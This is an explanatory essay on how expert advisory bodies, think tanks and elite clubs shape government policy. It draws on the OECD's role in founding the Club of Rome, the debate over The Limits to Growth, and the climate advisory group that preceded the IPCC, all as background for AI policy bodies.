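# Intergovernmental Advisory Bodies and Think-Tank Networks in AI Policy

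## How expert bodies can influence governments

Intergovernmental organisations, whose members are states, include the United Nations (UN) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. These organisations and their member governments often consult outside experts about problems that officials do not understand well or that will outlast their time in post. Economic growth and its limits were such a problem in the 1960s, when an OECD circle helped to create the Club of Rome, and climate change became one in the 1980s. Since 2018 governments have set up similar bodies for artificial intelligence (AI), including expert groups, scientific panels and AI safety institutes, which are state bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks.

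The experts on such bodies rarely decide anything themselves. They may still contribute to agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials consider rather than what officials decide. The extent of their influence is hard to establish, and political scientists have argued about it for decades.

### Kinds of body, and four questions to ask of them

An advisory body is a group of experts whom a government or organisation appoints to advise it, without power to decide. The OECD convened one on AI in 2018. A scientific assessment evaluates existing research for policymakers but does not set policy. The panel that produces it may be large and permanent, like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). A think tank is an organisation outside government that produces research and proposals to influence policy, such as the Hudson Institute, which the American futurist Herman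 Kahn directed around 1970. A private elite club has the looser purpose of bringing business and political leaders together away from the public. The best known is the World Economic Forum, which meets annually in Davos, Switzerland.

Readers can better judge how far to trust an expert body's advice by asking who appoints its members, who funds it, who approves its text, and who must respond than by knowing only what kind of body it is.

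Selecting the members of an expert body narrows the range of opinion before its work begins. Governments nominate some experts. Others serve in a personal capacity, representing neither an employer nor a state, but someone still has to select them. *How Powerful are Transnational Elite Clubs?* (Graz, 2003) reports that about 30 leaders of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) attended the World Economic Forum in 2001 and publicly denounced the repression of demonstrators outside. Most of them did not return the next year, either because the Forum did not invite them or because they declined.

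Expert bodies need money for meetings and staff, and whoever provides it can stop. Sponsorship, meaning the money, staff or premises that a state, foundation or company gives to an expert body, can also change the body's purpose. The World Economic Forum began by paying management experts to teach business leaders. According to Graz, from the late 1980s the largest multinationals instead paid the Forum for its network and for a chance to spread their own outlook.

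Sponsors can be hard to identify. *What investors want from whom* (Batselé and Hafner, 2024) traces the history of APPI, an association that Western companies founded in 1958 to win better legal protection for foreign investments. The oil companies behind it recruited banks to conceal their own role. The association settled in Geneva under a Swiss banker, partly because Switzerland looked neutral.

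Experts who approve their own report can publish whatever they agree on. Some bodies, such as the IPCC, instead require governments to agree to a report's summary, often line by line, before it is published. This makes the conclusions harder for governments to disown, but limits the text to wording that every delegation will accept. In both cases, the secretariat, the permanent staff who organise the work, often writes the drafts and may have more say over the wording than the members named on the cover.

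Governments usually have no duty to reply to the advice they receive. A World Economic Forum task force presented a draft proposal on bringing poor countries into the digital economy to the 2000 Okinawa summit of leading industrial states, but the heads of government did not have to read it or respond. When officials must answer in writing, someone will notice if they ignore a recommendation. Later researchers also have a record of what the government refused and why.

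### Three routes into policy

Shared membership is probably the easiest way for an expert group to influence governments. A group of colleagues forms a view of a problem, and an organisation that needs experts on it appoints one of them for her record in the field. She brings the group's vocabulary and earlier papers, and some of both end up in the organisation's report. An official who reads that report and the group's own papers may then take them for independent opinions, though they are closer to a single opinion.

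Such overlaps are common. Kahn and Aurelio Peccei, the Olivetti executive who had co-founded the Club of Rome, both took part in the first Davos symposium in 1971. Diana Crane, who studied international scientific associations, concluded that expert committees and an "invisible college" of people spread across several organisations often had more political influence than the associations themselves. Haas (1992) builds on her finding in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on experts in world politics, and suggests looking for names that recur on delegation lists and among the people who draft background reports.

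Sponsorship works at an earlier point. A sponsor who thinks a problem deserves attention pays for a meeting and then for a study. When officials need something to read on the subject some years later, that study is available, while studies that nobody funded were never written. This influence doesn't require bribing an author. APPI's member companies could call on experienced lawyers, who drafted an investment treaty, a scheme to insure investors against political risk, and a procedure for arbitration between investors and states. APPI could therefore give officials detailed legal drafts, whereas a poorer group might have had only a complaint to offer.

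Experts with access can advise officials in person. In meetings, they learn what worries the officials and which options are still open, so they can return with advice in a form the officials can use. Timing also matters a lot. *How to be heard as a small fish in a big pond* (2016), a Stockholm Resilience Centre summary of research on NGOs, advises groups that want to affect UN environmental policy to join early in the decision process, when NGOs have the most influence.

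### Why officials listen

Haas's explanation starts from officials' uncertainty. Officials who face a thinning ozone layer may not know what causes it, what will happen next, or even what their own country's interest is. A crisis often makes them realize this and turn to specialists. By interpreting the problem, the specialists determine which remedies look sensible. If they then take up posts in ministries and international secretariats, their interpretation becomes routine and can outlast the crisis.

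Haas used the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts who have four things in common. They share values that give them a reason to act, and they share beliefs about what causes a problem and what policy should follow. They agree on how to tell good evidence from bad. They also have a common policy enterprise, a set of practices they direct at the problem because they believe this will make people better off.

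Economists as a whole are not an epistemic community, because they share methods but not a programme, though Keynesian economists might be one. Interest groups have a programme but lack common causal beliefs. Haas's test is that if the evidence turned against an epistemic community's causal beliefs, its members would withdraw from the debate, while an interest group would carry on. In disputes over whaling, he distinguishes the whale scientists from both the managers of the whaling industry and the environmental campaigners.

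This standard is demanding, and real groups may not meet it. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, studied the American experts who developed the idea of nuclear arms control and found several factions, united mainly against common rivals. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, criticized research for barely moving beyond the original volume and for mostly examining groups of scientists, often in single cases. Single cases are weak evidence of how often experts succeed, because scholars tend to pick episodes in which experts were prominent.

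Haas also thought that some officials ask for advice because they want support for a policy they have already chosen, and someone to blame if it fails. He adds that the experts these officials call in sometimes push the policy in a direction the officials never intended.

Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues (2015), in *NGO Influence in International Organizations*, explain the same relationship as an exchange. An international organisation needs technical knowledge, the views of affected groups and reports of rule-breaking, which it cannot easily produce itself. (Haas reports that only 13 per cent of UN staff held doctorates in the 1980s.) Outside groups have this information and supply it in return for access to decision-makers. The organisation knows that a group will select facts that suit its cause, so it screens applicants. But thorough screening takes substantial resources, so some bias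 gets through and policy shifts slightly towards the group.

To test this, Tallberg and colleagues surveyed more than 400 NGOs active in five organisations and interviewed officials. The results supported the exchange account at the UN and its environment programme, and partly supported it at three regional organisations. Three rival explanations (the NGO's wealth, its membership of transnational networks and its ability to mobilise public opinion) had mixed support or none. The finding on wealth is a reason not to assume that money buys influence directly, though it covers only the lobbying group's own resources and not who paid for the conference. The survey was also limited to NGOs, and appointed experts may behave differently because they already have access when they start work.

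The two accounts differ on how bias affects an expert's influence. In Haas's account, experts have influence because officials accept their claim to knowledge, so an expert whom officials came to see as partisan should lose influence. In the exchange account, officials expect partisanship and allow for it when they weigh the advice. Both accounts could apply to the same panel, which might include one member for her knowledge and another because of whom he represents.

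### How to test a claim of influence

Text tracing means comparing an expert body's wording with later laws or declarations to see what governments adopted. A match is most persuasive when the phrase is unusual, but even then the experts may have taken it from an official's draft. Researchers on interest groups use a broader version, which compares what a group wanted with what it got. According to *Studying Preference Attainment using Spatial Models* (Vannoni, 2026), the field has recently converged on this method after decades of competing definitions.

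Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, explains how comparing what a group wanted with what it got can give a wrong estimate of its influence. A group may get what it wanted because the public wanted it too, or get nothing it asked for but still have prevented something worse.

Checking the order of events is useful because advice that came after a decision cannot have caused it. But the public order of events can mislead. In September 1959 the president of the World Bank, Eugene Black, called for a new body to unite the world's private investors. APPI had existed since the previous year, though a reader of the speech might think it was created in response. Batselé and Hafner think one of APPI's members, a director of Standard Oil of New Jersey, was probably behind the appeal.

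Researchers could learn this only from archives, which open slowly. Ballor and Pitteloud (2025) note in *The rise and fall of private advocacy forums* that a 30-year embargo is typical, which is why their internal sources stop in the mid-1990s. Under the same embargo, the records of an AI expert group that met in 2018 would open in 2048. Opened archives also have gaps. Batselé and Hafner found very little correspondence between APPI and the UN in the UN's files, although much more had probably existed.

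Researchers studying recent events depend on interviews, and the people they interview have reasons to distort the truth. Lobbyists tell their members that they changed the outcome, and officials insist that nobody swayed them. Dür gives an example from European trade policy, where NGOs complain of the power of business and business lobbyists complain of the power of NGOs. He also warns that if the important conversation took place in private, a researcher who finds no trace of it may wrongly conclude that there was no influence.

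The hardest part of showing that experts influenced a policy is establishing whether it would have been adopted without them. Haas proposes identifying credible alternatives that the experts' influence ruled out, and comparing countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not, before, during and after their involvement. This work is slow, and agenda-setting makes it slower. Dür gives the hypothetical example of a European law that passes with almost no lobbying. Lobbyists may have had nothing left to do because they had already shaped the proposal before it became public.

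It also helps to decide beforehand what would count as influence. An oil industry forum once stopped a European compensation fund for oil spills, yet a case study described it as not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions. Dür thought this too strict, which seems reasonable given that the forum had got what it wanted.

### What a seat in a club proves

Elite clubs work through informal conversation, so researchers can seldom trace a formal decision to someone's attendance at a meeting. Critics of these clubs rely heavily on membership lists, which are the easiest evidence to collect but don't show this link. When Graz studied the World Economic Forum, he tried to gather better evidence by sending a questionnaire to 715 business participants. The Forum's director general told him to stop, and he received too few replies for meaningful statistics.

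Graz's interviews suggest that people came to the Forum to make deals, save on business travel or be seen, rather than to act as a planning committee for the world. The Forum's task forces relied on leaders under 40 who had to prove their value within five years to stay in the club. One of them advised caution about sharing information, because others would use it to raise their own profile. Graz does not deny that the participants are powerful, but he argues that they need parliaments, ministries and public consent to turn a shared opinion into policy. He also argues that the exclusiveness that makes the club attractive weakens its claim to speak for anyone else. Ballor and Pitteloud similarly argue that diagrams of who sits on which boards are circumstantial evidence of power, and that business associations whose members met regularly often struggled to agree on anything specific.

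Stephen Gill studied the Trilateral Commission, a private forum of leaders from North America, Europe and Japan. In his view, which Graz quotes at length, such councils are places where officials and business people get to know and educate one another, rather than a shadow government. They come away with similar ideas of what is normal and what is unthinkable. On this structural view of power, a council's influence lies in the options that nobody in the room would raise, so it is a mistake to look for a decision that the council caused.

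Gill's account is plausible but hard to disprove, because it does not predict traceable decisions and so their absence is not evidence against it. One way to test it is to look at what happens when people without the shared background take office. Ballor and Pitteloud cite research on the first Trump administration, whose senior officials had few or no ties to the forums that earlier American cabinets had frequented. American policy turned from open markets towards economic nationalism. That fits Gill's account, but the new president had also campaigned against free trade, so the shift cannot show that the missing ties caused it.

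## 1965–1979: the OECD and the Club of Rome

The Club of Rome was a small group of scientists, officials and industrialists who wanted governments to plan for long-run global problems. It is best known for *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a short book of computer scenarios in which a growing world economy outran the planet's resources. Historians can study the Club more closely than most private clubs because the OECD's files from the period are open and several of the people involved wrote memoirs. *‘Born in the corridors of the OECD’* (Schmelzer 2017) uses those files to show that the Club grew out of the OECD. This is surprising because the OECD's economists treated growth as a central aim of policy.

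### A speech and a failed meeting

In September 1965 Aurelio Peccei, an executive at Fiat and Olivetti, gave a speech in Buenos Aires about the coming decade. *The Limits to Influence* (Churchill, 2006), a doctoral thesis on the Club of Rome and Canada, reports that his main worry was a second industrial revolution based on computers. American research spending had passed $20 billion, about 70 per cent of it federal money. Peccei expected Europe to fall far behind, and poor countries even further.

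Alexander King, a British chemist, was then the OECD's science director. He had never heard of Peccei, and accounts differ on how the speech reached him. In Schmelzer's version, the Soviet science official Dzhermen Gvishiani read it and sent it to Carroll Wilson, an American delegate to the OECD's science policy committee, who forwarded it to King's office. Churchill has Gvishiani sending it to King directly. The Club of Rome's *A seed planted for the planet* (2026) credits Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, with having the speech translated and circulated in Washington. Schmelzer's version looks the most reliable because he names the intermediary and cites Peccei's own memoir, though Rusk may have circulated the speech as well.

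King and Peccei met in Paris in 1966 and found that they agreed about almost everything. They then invited 30 to 40 European scientists, economists and officials to a two-day meeting in Rome, almost certainly in April 1968. Churchill and the Club itself give that date, as do *The original six* and *The Club of Rome and CACOR*, two pages on the website of J. Rennie Whitehead, a Canadian government science adviser who later joined the Club. A chapter of his *Memoirs of a Boffin*, on the same website, gives April 1967, but it also has the founders meeting in Geneva in "1987–88", so its dates need checking.

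King called the meeting "a monumental flop". Erich Jantsch, an OECD consultant, had written a background paper on planning for the whole world as one system, and the guests spent much of their time discussing what "system" meant in English and in French. Six of the participants ate at Peccei's flat afterwards and decided to keep talking. They were Peccei, King, Jantsch, Hugo Thiemann of the Battelle research institute in Geneva, the Dutch international relations expert Max Kohnstamm, and Jean Saint-Geours of the French finance ministry. According to the Club of Rome's own history, they concluded that they did not understand the subject well enough and should spend a year educating themselves.

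### Members from OECD committees

Only existing members of the Club could propose new ones, and they mostly proposed people they already knew. Many of those people sat on OECD committees. King was secretary of the Committee on Science and Technology Policy, the Japanese economist Saburo Okita chaired it, and Thiemann and Whitehead were its vice-chairmen. All four joined the Club, and all but Whitehead sat on its executive committee. So did Eduard Pestel, a professor from Hannover who served with Whitehead on NATO's science committee. When the executive committee met in Vienna in December 1969, its guests included Gvishiani and Thorkil Kristensen, who had stepped down as the OECD's Secretary-General that September.

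Ideas and people also moved in the other direction. In February 1969 Kristensen, still in office, gave the OECD's member governments a statement on the "problems of the modern society", which King's committee had been examining since 1967. Also in 1969, he formed a group of ten experts to study these problems, four of whom reportedly belonged to the Club. If so, the group's advice was not independent of the Club's.

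Schmelzer points to a possible source for the OECD's phrase inside the organisation. Cornelius Castoriadis, a Marxist philosopher who worked there as an economist, had used the phrase about modern society in a 1965 lecture, before King and Peccei met. The phrase may also have come from the Club, whose members spoke of a "problematique", a tangle of problems that governments could not solve one at a time.

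In the autumn of 1968 the OECD held a symposium on long-range forecasting at the Rockefeller Foundation's centre in Bellagio, on Lake Como. The participants signed a declaration on the need for planning in the face of social and ecological dangers. Andersson (2019) writes in *The future of the Western world* that this meeting led to the creation of the Club, but the dates do not fit. The dinner in Rome took place that April, and the published proceedings date the symposium from 27 October to 2 November. The Club dates the symposium to June, which is also after the dinner. The symposium probably mattered more for the Club's choice of method. Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who built computer models of industrial firms, gave a paper at the symposium, and he and Peccei both wrote reflections for the proceedings.

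### Who paid

Peccei wanted the Club to be independent of its funders, so it had no paid staff and almost no budget, and others covered its expenses. The Agnelli Foundation sponsored the Rome meeting. The Agnelli family were the main shareholders of Fiat, where Peccei worked and where his secretaries did the Club's paperwork. According to Churchill, Whitehead estimated that Peccei spent more than $200,000 a year on the Club's activities. Governments and business groups that hosted the Club's annual meeting usually provided the premises and often paid the travel costs.

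The arrangement protected the Club from any single outside sponsor but left it dependent on Peccei. After he died in 1984, his colleagues had no ready source of funds, and they argued for a long time about whether to appoint paid staff.

The largest early grant went to the study that became *The Limits to Growth*. Peccei had first turned to Hasan Ozbekhan, a systems theorist who argued that only a change of values in the West could solve the world's problems. Whitehead heard Ozbekhan present his scheme in Vienna and told Peccei that neither politicians nor the public would understand it. Peccei was upset enough to weep. Ozbekhan presented a revised version at Bern in June 1970, but some members reportedly found it too humanistic and too loosely structured. Forrester then offered to adapt his industrial models to the whole world. The choice of his approach shaped the later dispute, because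 a computer model needs quantities such as tonnes and head counts, and Ozbekhan's argument about values had no obvious place in it.

Pestel, who sat on the board of the Volkswagen Foundation, took Forrester's proposal there. The foundation granted $200,000 in July 1970, according to *History of the Club of Rome* (Mbewe, Wambua and Yusuf, 2026). Churchill names the Volkswagen company as the funder, but Whitehead and the Club name the foundation. Pestel therefore had a role on both sides of the grant, though none of the accounts records whether he took part in the foundation's decision.

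### Dinner with the prime minister

Anitra Thorhaug, an early member, told Mbewe and colleagues that the Club hoped to have an effect by "whispering into the ears of those in power". Whitehead's memoir describes one such occasion in Canada. He worked in the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, and King had introduced him to Peccei around 1968. Peccei invited him to join the Club, but he held back because he thought his position might create a conflict of interest.

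When Peccei visited Ottawa around January 1970, Whitehead helped to arrange a small dinner at the residence of the prime minister, Pierre Trudeau. The guests included Trudeau's principal secretary, Marc Lalonde, and Senator Maurice Lamontagne, who had created the Senate's committee on science policy. Jean Chrétien, a young minister who later became prime minister himself, sat next to Whitehead. After the meal Trudeau arranged the chairs in a circle and led a long discussion of Peccei's concerns and what the Club might do about them. Peccei mentioned Whitehead's worry. Trudeau dismissed it, said that membership was compatible with his job, and asked him to stay in touch about ways in which the government could help the Club. Whitehead joined that month. (Churchill puts Trudeau's assurance in 1969.)

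The government paid about $20,000 towards the Club's annual meeting at Montebello, Quebec, in April 1971, where the MIT team reported on its progress. It later gave $25,000 to *Beyond the Age of Waste*, a Club project on materials, energy and food, and Whitehead writes that he arranged this money. He was therefore a civil servant obtaining public funds for a project of a private club he belonged to, which is close to the conflict he had feared. The sums were small, the prime minister knew of his membership, and there is no sign that Whitehead profited. Still, colleagues he advised about the Club would have needed to know that he was a member.

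The dinner is good evidence that the Club had access to Trudeau, but weak evidence that it persuaded him. Whitehead says that Trudeau already shared some of Peccei's concerns, and Churchill says the two men had separately come to favour long-range, technocratic planning. Trudeau may have influenced the Club as much as it influenced him. King later wrote that Trudeau had "stimulated our thinking on the Club's philosophy and methods".

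Club rules barred elected politicians from joining, which excluded Trudeau but not Lamontagne, who was a senator and therefore appointed. In 1974 Lamontagne, Whitehead and several others founded a Canadian association for the Club, with Trudeau's backing.

### What *The Limits to Growth* modelled

Dennis Meadows, a 28-year-old researcher at MIT, led the study. His co-authors were Donella Meadows, Jorgen Randers and William Behrens. Their model, World III, tracked population, industrial output, food production, remaining natural resources and pollution for the world as a whole.

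Models of this kind calculate the future in small steps. At each step the computer takes the size of a stock, adds what has flowed in and subtracts what has flowed out. Population, for instance, rises with births and falls with deaths. The flows depend on the other stocks. More people need more food, more factories use more resources and emit more pollution, and pollution reduces harvests and shortens lives. Some links reinforce themselves. Factories produce the machines for more factories, so output tends to grow by a percentage each year rather than by a fixed amount.

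The argument depends mostly on percentage growth. If the world has enough of some mineral for 100 years at today's rate of use, but use grows by 3 per cent a year, the mineral lasts only 47 years. If the deposit turns out to be five times as large, it lasts 94 years. New discoveries should therefore give little comfort to someone who believes that growth will continue at a steady percentage.

The team ran the model with different assumptions about resources, technology and policy. In runs where existing trends continued, population and living standards fell catastrophically within 50 to 100 years because resources ran short or pollution became unmanageable. To avoid this, the team wanted population and industrial output to level off deliberately, in what it called a state of equilibrium. Andersson summarises the message as a demand to limit population growth in developing countries and to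 halt industrial growth within about twenty years.

The scenarios described what would happen if the equations were right and people did not change course, and Whitehead complains that critics mistook them for prophecies. That defence is fair, but it makes the conclusions depend on the equations, which were crude. John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, and Chris Freeman, who led a science policy group at the University of Sussex, called the study unscientific. Freeman's group found that the projected collapse depended heavily on a few pessimistic assumptions. Whitehead admits that the model was simplistic but replies that getting the world's attention took a "blunt instrument", which may explain the book's success but does not support its conclusions.

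Later data have not settled the matter. Graham Turner, an Australian researcher, found in 2008 that three decades of statistics roughly matched the scenario in which trends continued. But collapse in that scenario comes only around the mid-twenty-first century, and until then many less alarming models would fit the data about as well.

### Economists and Argentinians object

The OECD's senior staff knew about the study before the public did. Members of the Club gave briefings on it at the OECD in 1970 and 1971, and King sent a confidential memorandum to the new Secretary-General, Emile van Lennep, in late February 1972, shortly before publication. King's science committee soon clashed with the OECD's economics and manpower departments. The economists re-examined the book's forecasts in 1972 and 1973. In internal papers they called the Club's members "prophetic seers" and denied that growth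 and the environment were inherently at odds.

The main disagreement was over whether economic growth requires using more material. In the mineral example above, use rises by 3 per cent every year until none is left. An economist would expect the price to rise long before then, leading firms to use less, recycle more and look for substitutes. The economy could then keep growing while consumption of the mineral levelled off. Meadows and his colleagues doubted that such adjustments would come fast enough, especially where pollution does its damage only after a long delay. The data available in 1972 could not settle the question, because the answer depended on how people would respond to scarcities that had not yet occurred.

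Researchers at the Fundación Bariloche in Argentina, who belonged to a school which held that trade with rich countries kept poor ones poor, had a different complaint. They asked who would still have a right to develop if the world had to stop growing, since a halt in the 1970s would have left most of humanity poor. They built their own model, in which a planned world economy put basic human needs and the development of poor countries first. The OECD's economists could not have welcomed this model any more than they welcomed *Limits*, because it left so little to markets.

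The Club had partly anticipated the objection. Its executive committee did not fully endorse the MIT study, and it printed a commentary in the same book. In it, the Club of Rome (1972) wrote that rich countries could justify their high level of development only as a base for organising a fairer distribution of the world's wealth. However, the study's model treated the world as homogeneous, so it could not show who would gain or lose from any policy.

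The second report to the Club, by Pestel and the systems engineer Mihajlo Mesarovic, appeared in 1974 and divided the world into ten regions. Andersson attributes such regional models to demands from Latin America and the Arab world. That can only be part of the explanation, because Pestel and Mesarovic had started work before *Limits* came out. The Volkswagen Foundation helped pay for this study too.

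A sharper change came in 1976 with *Reshaping the International Order*, by a team under the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen. Two years earlier, the UN General Assembly had adopted the New International Economic Order, a programme in which developing countries claimed a right to development and sovereignty over their natural resources. They also wanted a quarter of world manufacturing. Tinbergen's report supported their claims over resources and proposed a larger role for oil-exporting countries in international finance.

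*Reports to the Club of Rome* (2011) reviews the Club's first nine reports and finds that all but one of those after *Limits* retreated from its position, which many of the Club's own members evidently could not accept. It is therefore doubtful that the Club was an epistemic community by Haas's definition, because its members agreed that the world's problems were connected but not on the causes or on what governments should do.

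### Interfutures

In May 1975 the OECD's ministers, at Japan's request, set up a research project called Interfutures to examine the long-term future of the industrial countries and their relations with the developing world. Jacques Lesourne, a French engineer who had founded a consultancy in systems analysis, directed a team of forty consultants, including the American sociologist Daniel Bell and the French planner Bernard Cazes. The Toyota Foundation, the Ford Foundation and the German Marshall Fund paid part of the cost.

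The Toyota money came with a request from the foundation and the Japanese government for a separate study of changing values, which they received. Japanese officials had seen young people in the West turn against growth and feared the same would happen in Japan, which had industrialised even faster. Okita is another link between this project and the Club. He led Japan's delegation to the OECD, had sat on the Club's executive committee, and represented Japan on the Trilateral Commission.

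The team spent its first years assessing and rejecting the existing world models. From 1977 it concentrated on scenarios, in which experts combine forecasts about the economy, technology and society into several alternative accounts of the future. Andersson describes three. In one, high growth restored social peace in the West and gave poor countries new export markets. In another, low growth brought unrest in the West and resentment elsewhere. In the third, Western governments protected their industries, poor countries became more radical, and the two sides confronted each other openly. In her summary, none of the scenarios ended because the world had run out of resources. An official who used them to compare policies would be choosing between degrees of growth and conflict, without considering the central claim of *Limits*.

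Lesourne's team stated that growth had no physical limits. It saw the obstacles as social, because people in rich countries had begun to question profit, welfare states had perhaps grown too large in some places, and labour markets had become too rigid to adjust. Early drafts counted only some kinds of atmospheric pollution and cross-border environmental damage as true "world problems", and put the cost of solving them at 1 per cent of GDP. Ozbekhan had wanted Westerners to change their values to save the planet, but Interfutures treated such a change as a threat to growth.

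Andersson argues that ministers appointed Interfutures to draft an alternative to two radical visions of the future, the New International Economic Order and *The Limits to Growth*. Her evidence is strong for the New International Economic Order. An internal draft contained the sentence "Their problems are not ours" about the developing countries. Lesourne regarded the New International Economic Order as a form of global communism, and the project's questions were largely about how to draw the more advanced developing countries into an expanding world market.

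The case for *Limits* as a target is more circumstantial. Andersson points out that the same ministerial meeting declared the pursuit of growth to be governments' first responsibility. She also quotes Lesourne, who complained on French television in 1981 that "a ton of concrete called 'limits'" was blocking the future. But he said this six years after the ministers had acted, and it shows his motives rather than theirs. Andersson thinks the team used scenarios mainly because Lesourne was its director, and Japan had its own reasons for wanting the project. Interfutures certainly became an answer to *Limits*, but it is harder to say whether the ministers planned it as one.

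### What changed and what did not

The Club's clearest success was in setting the agenda. *The Limits to Growth* sold hundreds of thousands of copies within months and has since appeared in more than 30 languages. Even economists who thought it was nonsense had to answer it, and several teams built rival world models.

The network probably also had some influence on institutions. In February 1970 the OECD moved to create a preparatory committee on environmental problems relating to economic growth, and a permanent Environment Committee followed. *Limits* appeared two years later and so cannot have caused the first step, though King's circle had been raising the subject since 1967. But NATO was also planning environmental work by 1969, so the OECD might well have set up such a committee without King. The case for the network's influence is stronger for the International Institute for Applied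 Systems Analysis, a research centre in Austria that brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. It opened in 1972, and Churchill gives Peccei and Gvishiani part of the credit.

The OECD kept its growth objective. A 1973 OECD booklet placed environmental protection "in the framework of policies for economic growth", and ministers reaffirmed the objective in 1975. The oil crisis of 1973 and 1974 contributed to this by bringing inflation and unemployment. Officials who might have discussed the quality of life a few years earlier now wanted jobs and cheaper energy. The Club still kept its access. Van Lennep attended its meeting in 1976, while the OECD was paying Lesourne's team to argue the opposite case.

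In Canada, Trudeau met the Club three times before his government created a Department of the Environment. NiCHE, a network of Canadian environmental historians, blames the failure of his original plan for the department on the federal system and infighting between departments. Churchill found that the Club's influence in Canada faded quickly after 1984, the year Trudeau left office and Peccei died. Members had grown old and lost their contacts, and the new government preferred market-based policies.

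The Club also met heads of state and government in Salzburg in 1974, in Guanajuato in 1975 and near Stockholm in 1978. The participants agreed to publish no record, but Whitehead kept his notes from the 1978 meeting. According to these notes, one speaker said that most politicians understood the problems but took no decisions because voters would not accept the sacrifices. Peccei seems to have reached a similar view. Shortly before his death, he was preparing a paper on why governments, divided by borders and departments, could not deal with connected problems. The OECD's record also suggests a simpler explanation, that many officials understood the Club's argument and disagreed with it.

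## 1985–1990: the climate advisory group and the panel that replaced it

The Club of Rome was a private group, so governments could welcome its members and ignore its conclusions. Climate scientists in the 1980s were in a stronger position because intergovernmental organisations had asked for their advice. In 1986 those organisations appointed six eminent scientists who answered to almost nobody. In 1988 they created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and gave governments the power to set its agenda and approve its summaries. The IPCC became the model for later proposals for an "IPCC for AI".

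Two 1997 studies draw on interviews with participants. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala 1997) traces how the institutions developed. Agrawala had worked for the IPCC as an analyst, which gave him good access and perhaps some sympathy for it. *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change* (Franz 1997) follows the scientists' conclusions and who took them up.

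### New advice from old science

In October 1985, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) and the non-governmental International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU) hosted a meeting of 89 scientists from 29 countries in Villach, Austria. The scientists attended in a personal capacity, and the organisers asked them to set aside their governments' policies. They concluded that by about 2030 greenhouse gases could have the same warming effect as doubling the pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide. This would eventually warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5°C and raise sea levels by 20 to 140 centimetres. They urged scientists and policymakers to start exploring policies together, and asked the three hosts to set up a small task force that could, if necessary, prepare for a treaty.

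Franz compared Villach with earlier assessments and found that the science had hardly changed, although many accounts treat the meeting as the moment when scientists first agreed on the danger. American scientists had given the same warming range of 1.5 to 4.5°C in 1979. The report the Villach participants worked from even projected a slightly slower rise in carbon dioxide than earlier studies had.

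The advice was new, since participants at a similar conference in 1980 had thought it too early for a plan to manage carbon dioxide. In 1983 a US National Research Council panel had called for more research, and Thomas Malone, an American scientist who took part in the study, told Congress in 1984 that the situation required "caution not panic". At Villach, Malone said that he had changed his mind and that it was time to start drafting a convention.

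Franz gives several reasons for the change. Other gases, such as methane, together turned out to matter almost as much as carbon dioxide, so serious warming was expected within the lifetimes of the participants or their children. However, the American panel had known about these gases in 1983, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The participants also included engineers and government scientists from other fields, who realised that people were planning dams and coastal defences as if the climate would stay the same. In March 1985 governments had also adopted a convention on the ozone layer, so a climate treaty no longer looked hopeless.

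Franz also stresses that nobody at Villach had to defend the conclusions to a ministry at home. This let the scientists speak more boldly, but it also made their conclusions easier for governments to disown.

### Six advisers without a budget

The three hosts created the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases in July 1986, and each named two of its six members. The six included the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, Kenneth Hare of the University of Toronto, and Gordon Goodman, who directed the Beijer Institute, an environmental research centre in Sweden.

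Bolin later told Agrawala that he had been ambivalent about the group "because it had no money and no muscle". The members were not required to report to the governing bodies of the three organisations or to governments, and they had no defined list of topics. One observer compared them to private consultants to the organisations' heads. The officials who would have to carry out a climate policy had little say in the group's priorities and knew little about its work.

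Goodman found money elsewhere. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund, an American foundation, paid for two workshops in the autumn of 1987, at Villach and at Bellagio, the Italian town where the OECD had held its forecasting symposium in 1968. The fund says its grants to the Beijer Institute were its first in climate change. It also credits the project with creating the advisory group and contributing significantly to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Both claims seem overstated. The three sponsoring organisations set up the group, and the workshops came too late to help with the protocol, since the participants were already urging governments to ratify it.

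The grant also changed who did the work. Goodman planned the workshops with Michael Oppenheimer of the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, and George Woodwell of the Woods Hole Research Center. Bolin and Hare joined the steering committee, but the advisory group's other three members did not, and Agrawala reports that many of the six had little control over the meetings. In *How the IPCC Got Started*, Oppenheimer suggests that the advisory group's main achievement may have been to provide "official auspices" for a more activist set of experts, himself included. A foundation was therefore paying for proposals that would be issued in the name of a UN-sponsored body, though half its members had no part in planning them.

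Goodman also advised the World Commission on Environment and Development, which the Norwegian politician Gro Harlem Brundtland chaired. Several people told Franz that Goodman drafted the climate passages of the commission's widely read 1987 report. Those passages relied almost entirely on the 1985 Villach conference, so officials who read both the report and the Villach document were getting the views of the same group.

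### A speed limit for warming

About 50 scientists and technical experts attended the 1987 Villach workshop, which examined how warming would affect different regions. In November a smaller group, including officials from several governments, met at Bellagio to discuss policy. They proposed that governments limit warming to 0.1°C per decade and sea-level rise to between 20 and 50 millimetres per decade.

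Over a century, these limits allow 1°C of warming and 20 to 50 centimetres of sea-level rise. At that pace, warming would take 150 to 450 years to reach the 1.5 to 4.5°C that the 1985 conference had associated with doubled carbon dioxide. But a limit on the rate does not cap total warming, which would reach 3°C after three centuries at 0.1°C per decade. The group chose a rate because it worried that living things might not keep up. The temperature figure came from scientists who studied how fast tree species can migrate, and coastal engineers contributed evidence on how countries cope with a rising sea.

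The group then worked out that meeting the limit of 0.2°C of warming per decade would require cutting emissions of gases other than carbon dioxide by 50 to 66 per cent, which it thought existing technology could achieve. Meeting the 0.1°C limit could also require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by as much as 66 per cent, and the group saw no way to do this without burning much less fossil fuel.

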